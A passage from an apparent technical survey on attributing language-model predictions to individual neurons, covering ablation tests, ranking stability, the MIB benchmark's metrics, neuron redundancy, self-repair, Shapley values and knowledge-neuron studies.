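The group's success in the third row is meaningful only because removing all the neurons in those layers, as in the second row, does damage. If a layer had no influence on the prediction, keeping any handful of its neurons would preserve it. Removing only the six neurons, as in the first row, does more damage than removing all of them, so damage isn't a simple measure of importance. With the six gone, the remaining neurons in those layers may push the model towards words that can't follow "an".

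The distribution also includes a small cluster of prompts, not visible in the medians, on which ablating the six neurons had almost no effect. These included common expressions such as "to give you an", where the model can presumably complete the phrase in another way. It would be wrong to credit the six neurons for the next word of such a prompt, even though the group passes the test on most prompts. The test is also limited because it ablates the same six neurons on every prompt instead of scoring neurons separately for each one.

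### Stable rankings can be wrong

Researchers sometimes take it as a good sign if a method ranks the same neurons highly on different samples of text. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by removing parts of five models. The paper uses "neuron" to mean one row of a weight matrix in an attention block or an MLP. Each row produces one number in the matrix's output, and zeroing the row silences that number for every input.

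They compared seven ways of ranking the rows. One ranked them at random, and another by the average size of the weights in each row. A third, called Wanda, combined the weights with the size of the numbers they multiply, and a fourth used the average size of the row's output. The other three used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), integrated gradients, and a combination of those two rankings. They tested these methods on Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and Google's Gemma 3 12B.

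All the methods that needed text used 128 samples from Wikipedia articles. For each ranking, the researchers removed either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked rows and measured the model's perplexity on 256 other samples:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(actual next token))

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, about 128,000 for Llama 3. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B after removing 30 per cent of the rows.

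| Ranking | Correlation between rankings from 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows | Perplexity without the highest-ranked rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| LRP and integrated gradients combined | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 |

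The ranking by average activation hardly changed when the number of samples grew from 8 to 128, but removing its lowest-ranked rows made the model worse than one that assigns every token equal probability. The ranking was stable because the same rows tend to have large outputs on most text, which is weak evidence that the model's predictions depend on them. Wanda's ranking was even more stable and did worse. Among the rankings in the table, the three based on attribution were the least stable and by far the most accurate.

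Eswar and colleagues score each ranking by subtracting the perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows from the perplexity without the highest-ranked ones. A useless ranking should score about zero. Because perplexity can rise into the millions, the larger number determines most of the difference. Average activation scores 790,875 by subtraction, but dividing the two perplexities gives a ratio of only about 7, compared with about 14,000 for integrated gradients. LRP scores highest by subtraction, while the combined ranking scores highest by division.

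In a same-layer control, the researchers removed random rows, taking as many from each layer as LRP had selected in its lowest 30 per cent. Perplexity was 459, better than the 830 for LRP's own selection. The same control for integrated gradients gave 1,301, much worse than the method's own 97.8. So integrated gradients identified dispensable rows within each layer, while LRP's advantage over average activation in this test may come entirely from how many rows were removed from each layer. This is easy to miss because the paper compares both controls only with the combined ranking's 66.1.

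These rankings are averaged over 128 samples and describe which rows the model needs for ordinary text, so an explanation of one answer needs its own test. But the warning about stability also applies to single answers. If a method lists the same neurons each time someone rewords the Dallas question, it may just be listing neurons that are always active.

### Comparing scoring methods

Early comparisons of neuron scores relied heavily on removing neurons. Yu and Ananiadou set the highest-scoring neurons to zero and measured how far the correct answer fell in rank and probability, then did the same for several other scoring methods. In 2024, Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein, in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, also tested whether the selected neurons were sufficient to produce the answer. They compared neuron attribution with instance attribution, which traces an answer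 back to training examples. To compare them, they converted each method's results into the other's units, neurons or training examples, so that both methods produced a set of neurons to test.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* compares eight scores on a much larger scale. For each score, the researchers selected the five highest-scoring neurons per layer on a million prompts, grouped neurons that often appeared together, and tested the groups on 852,263 new prompts. A group counts as explaining a prompt if it passes three tests within at least one layer. Ablating the group must give a KL of at least 0.7. Ablating every neuron in the tested layers except a few always-active ones must also give a KL of at least 0.7. Keeping only the group and the always-active neurons must give a KL of at most 0.2.

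The table shows how many prompts the best 10,000 groups explain for each score. The first five rows use the gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction, unless the row gives another target.

| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation times gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation times gradient, for the token that actually came next in the text | 8.88% |
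| Activation times gradient, for the difference between the top two log probabilities | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups (control) | 2.91% |
| Activation times the size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

The control swaps neurons between groups within each layer, so each group keeps its size and its distribution across layers, and each neuron appears as often as before. This is stricter than drawing random neurons, because every neuron in the shuffled groups had already scored high on activation times gradient. Neurons chosen by scores that ignored the gradient did slightly worse than these shuffled groups. The activation matters too, since using the gradient alone explained about a third fewer prompts than using both.

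The differences among the top four scores are small and may depend on the test. Scoring the model's own top prediction has a built-in advantage because the tests measure changes to the model's predictions. The percentages also depend on how well the grouping works, so they can't show how often a list of neurons for a single prompt would pass.

Another way to compare methods is to test them on a task whose neurons have already been identified. An earlier study found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that carry out addition, including in questions about hours, months and weekdays. Activation times gradient, averaged over 256 prompts of each kind, placed 17 of the 28 in its top 40 for addition and 14 of the 15 relevant ones in its top 40 for weekdays. Forty neurons picked at random from the layer would include, on average, fewer than 0.1 of the 28. However, the earlier study's list also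 came from a kind of attribution method, so a method that disagrees with it isn't always wrong.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Results from different papers are hard to compare because their tasks, baselines and circuit sizes differ. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixes all three. The tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1 8B. Each input is paired with a fixed counterfactual input, and parts of the model outside the circuit take the values they have on that counterfactual.

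The benchmark doesn't require a researcher to choose one circuit size. It measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, and calculates two areas from the resulting curve:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the connections, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so its ideal value is 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. It recommends CPR for finding parts that help the model do well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task, including its mistakes.

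*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out two flaws in CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can make up for failures at others. The area also gives small circuits almost no weight, even though the ten sizes are spaced to emphasise them. Circuits with up to 1 per cent of the connections cover a hundredth of the horizontal axis, while those with 50 to 100 per cent cover half.

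Suppose method A has a faithfulness of 1 at every circuit size. Method B has a faithfulness of 0 up to 10 per cent of the connections, 3 at 20 and 50 per cent, and 1 when the circuit contains the whole model. A gets a CPR of about 1.0 and B gets about 2.05, although A reproduces the model perfectly with a tiny circuit and B does so only when it includes the whole model. CMD, where lower is better, ranks A first, with 0 for A and about 1.35 for B. A high CPR can therefore mean that a circuit exaggerates the model's behaviour. *Matryoshka Attribution* reports a score of 5.6 for its own method, which is currently first on the leaderboard, whereas a perfect copy of the model would get 1.

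A circuit of 200 neurons would hardly affect either area. Even at a single token position, 200 neurons are 0.04 per cent of Llama's 458,752, less than the smallest size on the benchmark's scale. *Matryoshka Attribution* addresses this with a measure called compactness, which plots circuit size on a logarithmic scale. It also replaces faithfulness with the share of inputs on which the circuit still scores the original answer above the counterfactual one, and this share can't exceed 1.

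*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises CMD for penalising methods that find components working against the answer. For example, suppose three components contribute −4, +3 and +3 to a total of 2, and their effects simply add up. A method that ranks them by absolute size takes the −4 first. Faithfulness is then −2 with one component, −0.5 with two and 1 with all three. A method that takes the positive components first gets 1.5, 3 and 1. Its distances from the ideal of 1 total 2.5, compared with 4.5 for the first method, so it gets the better CMD. Yet anyone explaining the model's behaviour would want to know about the −4. In this example, both methods give a distorted picture until they include all three components, so the whole curve is more informative than the area.

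Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to keep performed best on these tasks. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reported that a combination of several such methods achieved the best CPR and CMD. Arora and colleagues tested relevance patching on Llama 3.1 and describe it as the best attribution method on the benchmark. In their table, however, relevance patching and ordinary attribution patching applied to connections both have an average CMD of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random selection.

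The benchmark provides less evidence about neurons than these rankings suggest, because most of the results concern connections between whole MLP blocks and attention heads. The competition uses "neuron" to mean one of the individual numbers in a component's output to the residual stream, so a Llama MLP has 4,096 neurons instead of 14,336. Circuits made of these units had to be about 100 times larger in the agreement experiment. The scores are also averages over a task, as in that experiment.

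### Does ablation break the model?

The most common objection to all these tests is that they put the model into states that never occurred in training. If the model's answer changes after a researcher sets thousands of activations to zero, the unusual state may have caused the change, even if the removed neurons had no special role in producing the original answer.

Counterfactual values reduce this problem, and Mueller and colleagues use them partly because each component then takes a value it has on some actual input. The combination of values can still be unusual. If half the neurons have their values from "The parents" and the other half have theirs from "The parent", the combined values match neither the plural nor the singular sentence. Some researchers who study image classifiers go further and retrain the network after removing the features with high scores. This does little to explain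 the original model's answer, because the retrained network is a different model and may have learned to reach the answer in another way.

Eswar and colleagues compare the effects of removing equal numbers of high-ranked and low-ranked rows, so the general damage from losing 30 per cent of the model should affect both results and cancel out. They support this by noting that a random ranking gives a difference close to zero or below it. This is a good reason to include controls, but the damage may not be equal in the two cases. Silencing strongly active neurons changes the residual stream more than silencing nearly inactive ones, whether or not the answer depends on them. Random neurons from the same layers with similar activations would make a fairer comparison.

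The objection is also weaker when the result is specific. General damage would probably produce scattered or meaningless predictions, but ablating the "capital city first token" group for the Dallas question gave "Texas" a probability of 93.4 per cent, as expected from the explanation. General damage also can't easily explain why the model still favours the right verb when every neuron outside a circuit of 200 is set to its average value, since the unfamiliar state should, if anything, make that test harder to pass.

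### Can scores that add up still mislead?

Conservation can make a set of scores less trustworthy, even though the scores then account for the whole change in the target. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that have the conservation property and are also linear, meaning that if a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties. For reasonably flexible models, such as neural networks, a user of these methods can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at questions such as whether slightly increasing a feature would increase the output.

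A single neuron with a baseline of zero is enough to show why. Suppose its activation h is 1, and compare two possible models:

y = 2h

y = 6h − 4h²

In both models, the target is 0 at the baseline and 2 at the actual activation, so integrated gradients gives the neuron a score of 2. Raising the activation to 1.1 increases the target to 2.2 in the first model but lowers it to 1.76 in the second. The score does not reflect this difference because it depends only on the total change from the baseline. Relevance patching also gives 2 for both. Gradient times activation gives 2 and −2, which correctly shows the direction of small changes but gets the effect of ablation wrong in the second model.

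The theorem is about a model's inputs, but a similar argument applies to neurons if we treat one layer's activations as the inputs to the rest of the network. A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that doubling a neuron's activation will raise the target, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the score to choose a steering factor.

The conclusion is less severe for ablation, because integrated gradients gives the exact effect of ablating a neuron when only that neuron changes. In both example models, ablating the neuron would lower the output by 2. This exactness isn't guaranteed when several neurons share a total. In the earlier network with the cap, h1 and h2 each had a conductance of 1, although ablating either one alone changed nothing.

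Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question the scores are meant to answer, then running the model repeatedly to answer it directly. This is another reason to ablate the few hundred highest-scoring neurons and to treat the scores as a way of finding candidates. *Matryoshka Attribution* instead learns a ranking that directly optimises a chosen measure. It argues that the theorem doesn't apply to such a ranking, because only the order of the scores matters and they don't have to add up to a particular total.

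### Does a successful edit show where an answer came from?

Many studies finish by changing the selected neurons and showing that the model's answer changes as intended. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues gave a reason to be careful with this kind of evidence. They used a causal test to find the layers that seemed to store a fact, then edited the fact in different layers. Edits often worked in layers where the test had not located the fact, and the test's results were almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit.

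Large steering factors raise the same problem, and an inactive neuron is the extreme case. Suppose a neuron's output weights strongly promote "Houston", but its activation on the Dallas question is 0. Setting the activation to 20 might make the model answer "Houston". But the neuron contributed nothing to the original answer, "Austin", and ablating it would have no effect.

An edit also needs controls, such as changes of the same size to random neurons from the same layer. If these controls produce the intended answer equally often, choosing neurons by score did not make the edit more successful.

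Even an edit that beats its controls doesn't rule out other explanations. Eswar and colleagues say they don't claim their selected rows are necessary or the only ones that would work, since different methods can find different sufficient sets. A successful edit by itself shows only one way to control the model. To claim that the answer came from those neurons, researchers also need to show that the original answer fails without them.

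## Neurons that substitute for or depend on one another

Ablating a neuron may not change the answer if another neuron can take its place, which makes it hard to show that the answer depends on that neuron. In the earlier network with the cap, ablating either of two neurons alone changed nothing, but ablating both removed the whole output. Two neurons may also affect the answer only when both are active, in which case ablating either one removes their joint effect. A list with one score per neuron can't show which case applies.

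### Why one number is not enough

Compare the earlier network with one that needs both neurons:

either is enough: y = 2 × min(h1 + h2, 1)

both are needed: y = 2 × max(h1 + h2 − 1, 0)

When both activations are 1 and the baselines are 0, the target is 2 in each network. The table gives the scores of h1 and h2.

| Method | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one neuron | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
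| Restoring one neuron from the baseline | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Conductance, with both rising together | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Conductance gives the same scores for both networks, although one survives the loss of a neuron and the other doesn't. Ablation does distinguish them, but its scores add up to 0 in the first network and 4 in the second, when ablating both neurons lowers the target by 2 in each. The missing information is the interaction between the neurons:

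I(1, 2) = Δ(1, 2) − Δ(1) − Δ(2)

Here Δ is the fall in the target when the researcher ablates the neurons in brackets. The interaction is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 in the first network and 2 − 2 − 2 = −2 in the second. A positive value means the neurons can at least partly substitute for each other, and a negative value means they depend on each other.

Groups of three or more neurons can also have interactions that don't show up in any pair. A group of n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets, so fully describing its effect takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers in addition to the value with every neuron ablated. For six neurons that is 63 numbers, while a list with one score per neuron has six.

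### Six neurons for "an"

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* tests every subset of the six "an" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B described earlier. These neurons promote words that begin with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the model's top prediction is "essential", and ablating all six changes it to "crucial". On 100 prompts where the group had already passed their tests, the researchers ablated all the other MLP neurons in the group's six layers except four that are always active. They then kept each of the 64 possible subsets of the six in turn, ablating the rest, and measured the average KL divergence from the model's normal prediction. The table identifies each neuron by its layer.

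| Neurons kept | Average KL |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| Layers 5 and 14 only | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 only | About 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing one neuron at a time would lead someone to conclude that none of the six mattered. If they instead started with none and restored one at a time, they would give most of the credit to the neuron in layer 14, which alone lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. Yet the model hardly needs that neuron when the other five are present, and the pair in layers 5 and 12 lowers the divergence further than that neuron does alone.

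The researchers call this "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons make unequal but partly interchangeable contributions. Part of the pattern could come from the way KL measures change. Suppose the model is choosing between two words, "crucial" leads "essential" by 6 logits without the group, and each of the six neurons adds exactly 2 logits to "essential" whatever the others do. With all six, "essential" leads by 6 logits. Removing one neuron reduces the lead to 4, which barely changes the probabilities and gives a KL of 0.01. Removing three gives 0.68, and removing all six gives 5.97. These values are similar to the real ones, even though the hypothetical neurons don't interact in their effect on the logits. Removing one has little effect because the six together give "essential" a bigger lead than is necessary to make it almost certain.

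The subset results don't settle how much of the redundancy is of this kind, because they are all measured in KL divergence. For a single answer, this is easy to check by repeating the ablations with a logit difference as the target. In the invented example, the difference falls by 2 for each neuron removed, so each neuron gets full credit. In the network with the cap, the target itself doesn't change until both neurons are removed.

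Another group in the same model, made up of seven neurons that help it copy a name from earlier in the text, is not redundant. On a prompt about malware disguised as a file called "Delta.exe", the model predicts "Delta" as the next word, and ablating the group changes the prediction to "location". Removing just one member, neuron 6,134 in layer 23, raises the average KL from 0.05 to 7.37. This test again began with most other MLP neurons in the group's layers ablated, and in the intact model some of those neurons might make up for part of the loss.

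A high single-ablation score is good evidence that the model relied on a neuron, but a low score is weak evidence that it didn't. A low score shows only that the model could still produce the answer without that neuron when all the others were available.

### Self-repair

Unlike in the voting example, an ablation sometimes changes what the remaining neurons do. Later layers take the output of earlier layers as input, and may respond to a missing contribution in a way that restores the answer. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model could cause another to compensate. It also found that late MLP layers tend to reduce the score of the most probable token. If an ablation makes that token less dominant, these layers may reduce its score by less, so the score recovers.

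This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and would give a network an obvious reason to develop backups. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda then measured the effect for individual attention heads on varied text like that used in training. They found that self-repair was imperfect and noisy, its size varied between heads, and a sparse set of MLP neurons was responsible for part of it.

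Self-repair can hide much of what a component contributes, as a much-studied case shows. When GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "John gave a drink to" with the right name, three attention heads provide much of the support for that name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight known backup heads had increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held these eight at their normal outputs after removing the first three, the lead fell by a further 0.57. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

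Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be impossible to find by scoring the intact model. Suppose neuron h has an activation of 1 and adds 2 to the target. Neuron b stays at 0 while h is active, but if h is ablated, b switches to 1 and adds 2. A third neuron, n, stays at 0 whether or not h is ablated. In the intact model, the target's gradient with respect to both b and n is 2, and ablating either has no effect, so every score based on their activations, gradients and single ablations is the same for both. Only ablating h shows that b is a backup and n is irrelevant.

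Gradient times activation gives h a score of 2 here, because a small change in h isn't enough to switch on b. Ablating h gives a score of 0. When the two methods disagree like this, something may have compensated for the ablation, so the gradient isn't necessarily wrong.

It is less clear how often backups are dormant. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that what looks like a backup switching on is usually a component that was already opposing the removed signal. They asked four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct, to judge statements as true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, they identified one or two "core" neurons that accounted for much of the decision. Llama had one, in layer 18, and replacing its activation with the one it had on the opposite statement removed 52.7 per cent of the model's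 preference for the right verdict.

They then varied the strength of the core's signal. A strength λ of 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between them. For each later component r, they measured its contribution to the verdict at several strengths and fitted a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r × λ

If r switches on only when the core's signal disappears, its contribution should stay flat as λ falls and then jump. If r always counteracts the core, its contribution should rise steadily, which gives a negative γ_r. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at strengths of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well.

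This is the best evidence so far on self-repair by individual neurons, but it covers only one task, and the researchers only considered components whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Some of these were MLP neurons and others were directions in attention heads or MLPs. The researchers also tested the heads in GPT-2 Small that complete sentences with a name. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the straight line, all with negative slopes. This fits Gong and colleagues' figures, in which the backup heads already contributed 0.57 before anything was removed, so they were not fully dormant.

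The distinction matters for attribution because a gradient can capture a steady response but not a sudden switch. If later neurons always counteract a neuron, its gradient already includes their response, and its total effect may be small, as in the earlier example of cancellation. Scoring the neuron's direct effect as well would show how much of it the later neurons cancel.

Ahmad and colleagues also point out that zero is rarely a neutral value. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The halfway value, 2, favours neither verdict. Setting the neuron to 0 takes it below its value on the false statement, so on a true statement this ablation is a larger change than swapping in the false statement's activation. On a false statement, it strengthens the signal for "false" instead of removing it. When a pair of inputs is available, setting the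 neuron to the halfway value is a cleaner test of what the difference between the inputs contributes.

### When contributions add up

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, test directly whether the effects of pairs of neurons add up. They borrow the term "narrow-width approximation" for the assumption that ablating one neuron doesn't change another's contribution, and measure how far a pair departs from it with

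ε = |ΔF(i, j) − ΔF(i) − ΔF(j)| / |ΔF(i, j)|

The target F is the difference between the average logits of two sets of words, such as those that begin a refusal and those that begin a compliant reply. If ablating neuron i lowers F by 0.5, ablating j lowers it by 0.3, and ablating both lowers it by 0.9, then ε is 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11. Both two-neuron networks above have an ε of 1. The absolute value removes the sign, so ε can't show whether neurons substitute for each other or depend on each other.

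The researchers tested every pair among the 15 highest-scoring neurons in each of four models.

| Model | Average ε, same layer | Average ε, different layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.48 | 0.74 |

The last two rows are mostly noise, because the individual neurons had almost no measurable effect in those models and ε divides by a number close to zero. The Qwen3 4B figures exclude pairs in which neither neuron had a clear effect. For Llama, adding up single effects approximates the joint effect well within a layer but only roughly across layers, where the discrepancy averages about a quarter of the joint effect.

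The paper attributes the difference to the fact that neurons in the same layer read the same input, so ablating one can't change another's activation. Its conclusion that their effects add up exactly goes too far. The two neurons in the network with the cap can be in the same layer and still interact completely, because their outputs meet at a later neuron that saturates. The figure for Llama may be low largely because seven of its 15 neurons were in the last layer, after which there is almost no computation left in which their outputs could interact. That figure is not a good reason to assume additivity in layer 10.

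The result also covers only the top 15 neurons, which would never include a dormant backup because its score is low by definition. Low values of ε show that pairs of these neurons don't interact much, but they can't rule out substitutes elsewhere in the model.

### Remedies and their costs

The quickest check compares the sum of the neurons' individual ablation effects with the effect of ablating them all together. Suppose ablating 20 neurons one at a time lowers the logit difference by a total of 2, but ablating them together lowers it by 6. At least some of them must be able to substitute for one another. If the individual effects add up to 6 and the joint effect is 2, some depend on each other or lie on the same path, as when an early neuron acts mainly through another of the 20 in a later layer. A careful researcher will probably have run the individual ablations already, so the comparison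 takes one extra run, but it doesn't identify the neurons responsible.

Testing pairs can do that, with one run per pair on top of the single ablations. The 50 highest-scoring neurons form 1,225 pairs, which is manageable for one question, but the 257 activations from the Dallas question form 32,896. Testing pairs can still miss most of the redundancy in a larger group. In the "an" test, removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 raised the KL to only 0.65, while removing the third neuron as well raised it to 2.20.

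To find substitutes outside the list, a researcher can ablate the listed neurons and score the rest of the model again. Gong and colleagues do this for attention heads. They measure the effect of ablating each head in the intact model and again after removing the three main heads, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation in the intact model and 0.665 for the GradDrop correction described earlier. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed and not just on the amount of damage.

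Ablating each candidate separately is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons, but a gradient-based version did almost as well, at 0.938. For neurons, the version with the simplest gradient score would take one forward and one backward pass in the intact model, then one of each with the listed neurons ablated. Nobody has yet shown that this works as well for neurons as for heads, and even for heads the evidence is much weaker outside this one well-studied case. Across 12 further tests, the correlation between the ranking and an independent measure of repair was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12.

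Shapley values, which come from game theory, spread the credit by averaging over every subset. Let v(S) be the target when only the neurons in S keep their activations and the other n − |S| neurons on the list are at their baselines. The Shapley value of neuron i is then

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every subset S that doesn't contain i. An equivalent description is easier to picture. Put the neurons in a random order, restore them one at a time, and record how much the target changes when neuron i arrives. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders.

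An exact calculation requires v for every subset of the n neurons, which takes 2ⁿ runs. That is 64 runs per prompt for the six "an" neurons, about a million for 20 neurons, and more than 10⁷⁷ for 257. Sampling random orders makes larger groups feasible, although 500 orders of 257 neurons would take about 128,500 runs. Gong and colleagues mention an earlier method, Neuron Shapley, that also averages effects over many subsets.

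Shapley values add up to a group's total effect, so they can't all be zero when the group matters. But they don't show whether neurons substitute for or depend on one another. Suppose two neurons have a total effect of 2. If either neuron is enough, the first one added contributes 2 and the second contributes 0. If both are needed, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 2. Averaged over both orders, each neuron gets 1 in either case. For a single answer, reporting the results for every subset of a handful of important neurons is usually more informative than calculating Shapley values for hundreds.

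### "A sufficient set", not "the mechanism"

Because neurons can be redundant, several different lists of them can pass the same test. In the "an" group, keeping the neurons in layers 5 and 14 preserves the prediction almost perfectly, and keeping those in layers 5 and 12 preserves most of it. A researcher who stopped at the first pair could easily present it as the explanation. Different attribution methods can also produce different lists. Eswar and colleagues found that the top 1 per cent of weight-matrix rows chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation and the top 1 per cent chosen by integrated gradients overlapped by only 3 to 6 per cent, yet zeroing either set made the models refuse harmful requests more often.

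A list of neurons that passes the test of keeping only those neurons should therefore be called "a sufficient set", and the description should include the test's conditions. For the "an" group, an accurate description is that six neurons are enough to preserve most predictions after "an" when four always-active neurons also remain, the other MLP neurons in the same six layers are set to zero, and the rest of the model runs normally. Calling the six neurons "the mechanism for choosing a word after 'an'" would imply that no other set would work, which the subset tests contradict, and that nothing outside the six layers matters, which those tests didn't examine.

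If ablating a group of neurons changes the answer, the group was necessary in that test, but its individual members may not have been. If ablating one neuron leaves the answer unchanged, the model did not need that neuron to give the answer, but the neuron may still have played a part in producing it.

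## Whether the scores survive a rewording or a rerun

If either of two neurons is enough to produce an answer, a small change in the question may move the credit from one to the other. A researcher who scores neurons on "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and then on "Dallas is in a state. Name its capital." could get two very different lists, even though the model answers "Austin" both times. The lists might also differ because the scores contain errors, or because the new wording makes the model compute the answer differently.

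A per-instance score can be correct for one input without applying to any other, so two lists can differ without either being wrong. But the difference limits the claims they can support, because saying that certain neurons represent Texas, or store the fact that its capital is Austin, implies that they matter for other wordings too. Agreement between lists isn't enough to support such claims either, since Eswar and colleagues found that very stable rankings can be poor guides to what a model needs.

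### Measuring agreement

To compare two wordings of a question, a researcher first has to decide which scores to match up. Rewording changes the tokens and their positions, so a neuron's score at the sixth token of one version may have no counterpart in the other. The researcher can compare only the positions that both versions share, such as "Dallas" and the last token, or add up each neuron's scores over the whole prompt.

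Spearman's rank correlation then compares the complete order of the neurons:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of neurons and d is the difference between a neuron's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Top-100 overlap is usually the share of the 100 highest-scoring neurons in one list that are also among the 100 highest in the other, so it ignores most of the order. This invented example has six neurons and uses the top two.

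| Neuron | Score, wording 1 | Score, wording 2 | Score, wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.04 |
| B | 1.50 | 1.60 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.01 | 2.00 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.50 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| F | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Top-2 overlap with wording 1 | | 1 | 0 |
| Rank correlation with wording 1 | | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The same two neurons score highest under wordings 1 and 2, while two others score highest under wording 3. Yet wording 3 has a higher rank correlation with wording 1 than wording 2 does, because wording 2 reverses the order of four neurons that hardly matter. A real layer has thousands of neurons with tiny scores, and their order can largely determine the rank correlation. A low rank correlation is therefore less worrying than a low overlap between the top-scoring neurons.

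The overlap between two lists of top neurons depends on the cutoff, and a neuron can drop out of the top 100 after a trivial change in its score. Overlap also has to be compared with chance. Each of Llama's layers has 14,336 neurons, so two random lists of 100 from the same layer would share 0.7 neurons on average, an overlap of 0.007.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, propose a measure that needs no cutoff. They divide each list of scores by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares), put the n lists side by side in a matrix, and calculate

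R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

where σ₁ is the matrix's largest singular value, which is larger when the lists point in similar directions. With only two lists, R² equals the absolute value of their cosine similarity. It is almost 1 for wordings 1 and 2 and 0.04 for wordings 1 and 3, as the scores would suggest. Because of the absolute value, two lists with exactly opposite signs also get 1, so the signs need a separate check.

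### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, by Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), is the best-known search for neurons that matter across wordings. It appeared at a conference in 2022. The study used a version of BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks, with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, one prompt was "The capital of Ireland is", followed by a blank.

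The researchers took their prompts from ParaRel, a dataset with several templates for each relation. After dropping relations with fewer than four templates, they had 27,738 facts across 34 relations, averaging 8.63 templates per relation. For every prompt, they scored the neurons at the blank using integrated gradients, with 20 steps from zero and the probability of the correct answer as the target. In their formula, only the activation of the neuron being scored changes, so the score approximates the effect of ablating that neuron.

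For each prompt, they then kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score. Of these, they kept only those that passed this threshold on more than 70 per cent of the prompts about the same fact. For each relation, they raised or lowered that percentage in steps of five points until the facts had between two and five neurons on average.

The filtering left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The number is small partly because the procedure adjusts the second filter until few neurons remain. Better evidence comes from comparing these neurons with ones chosen by activation alone and filtered in the same way.

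| | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
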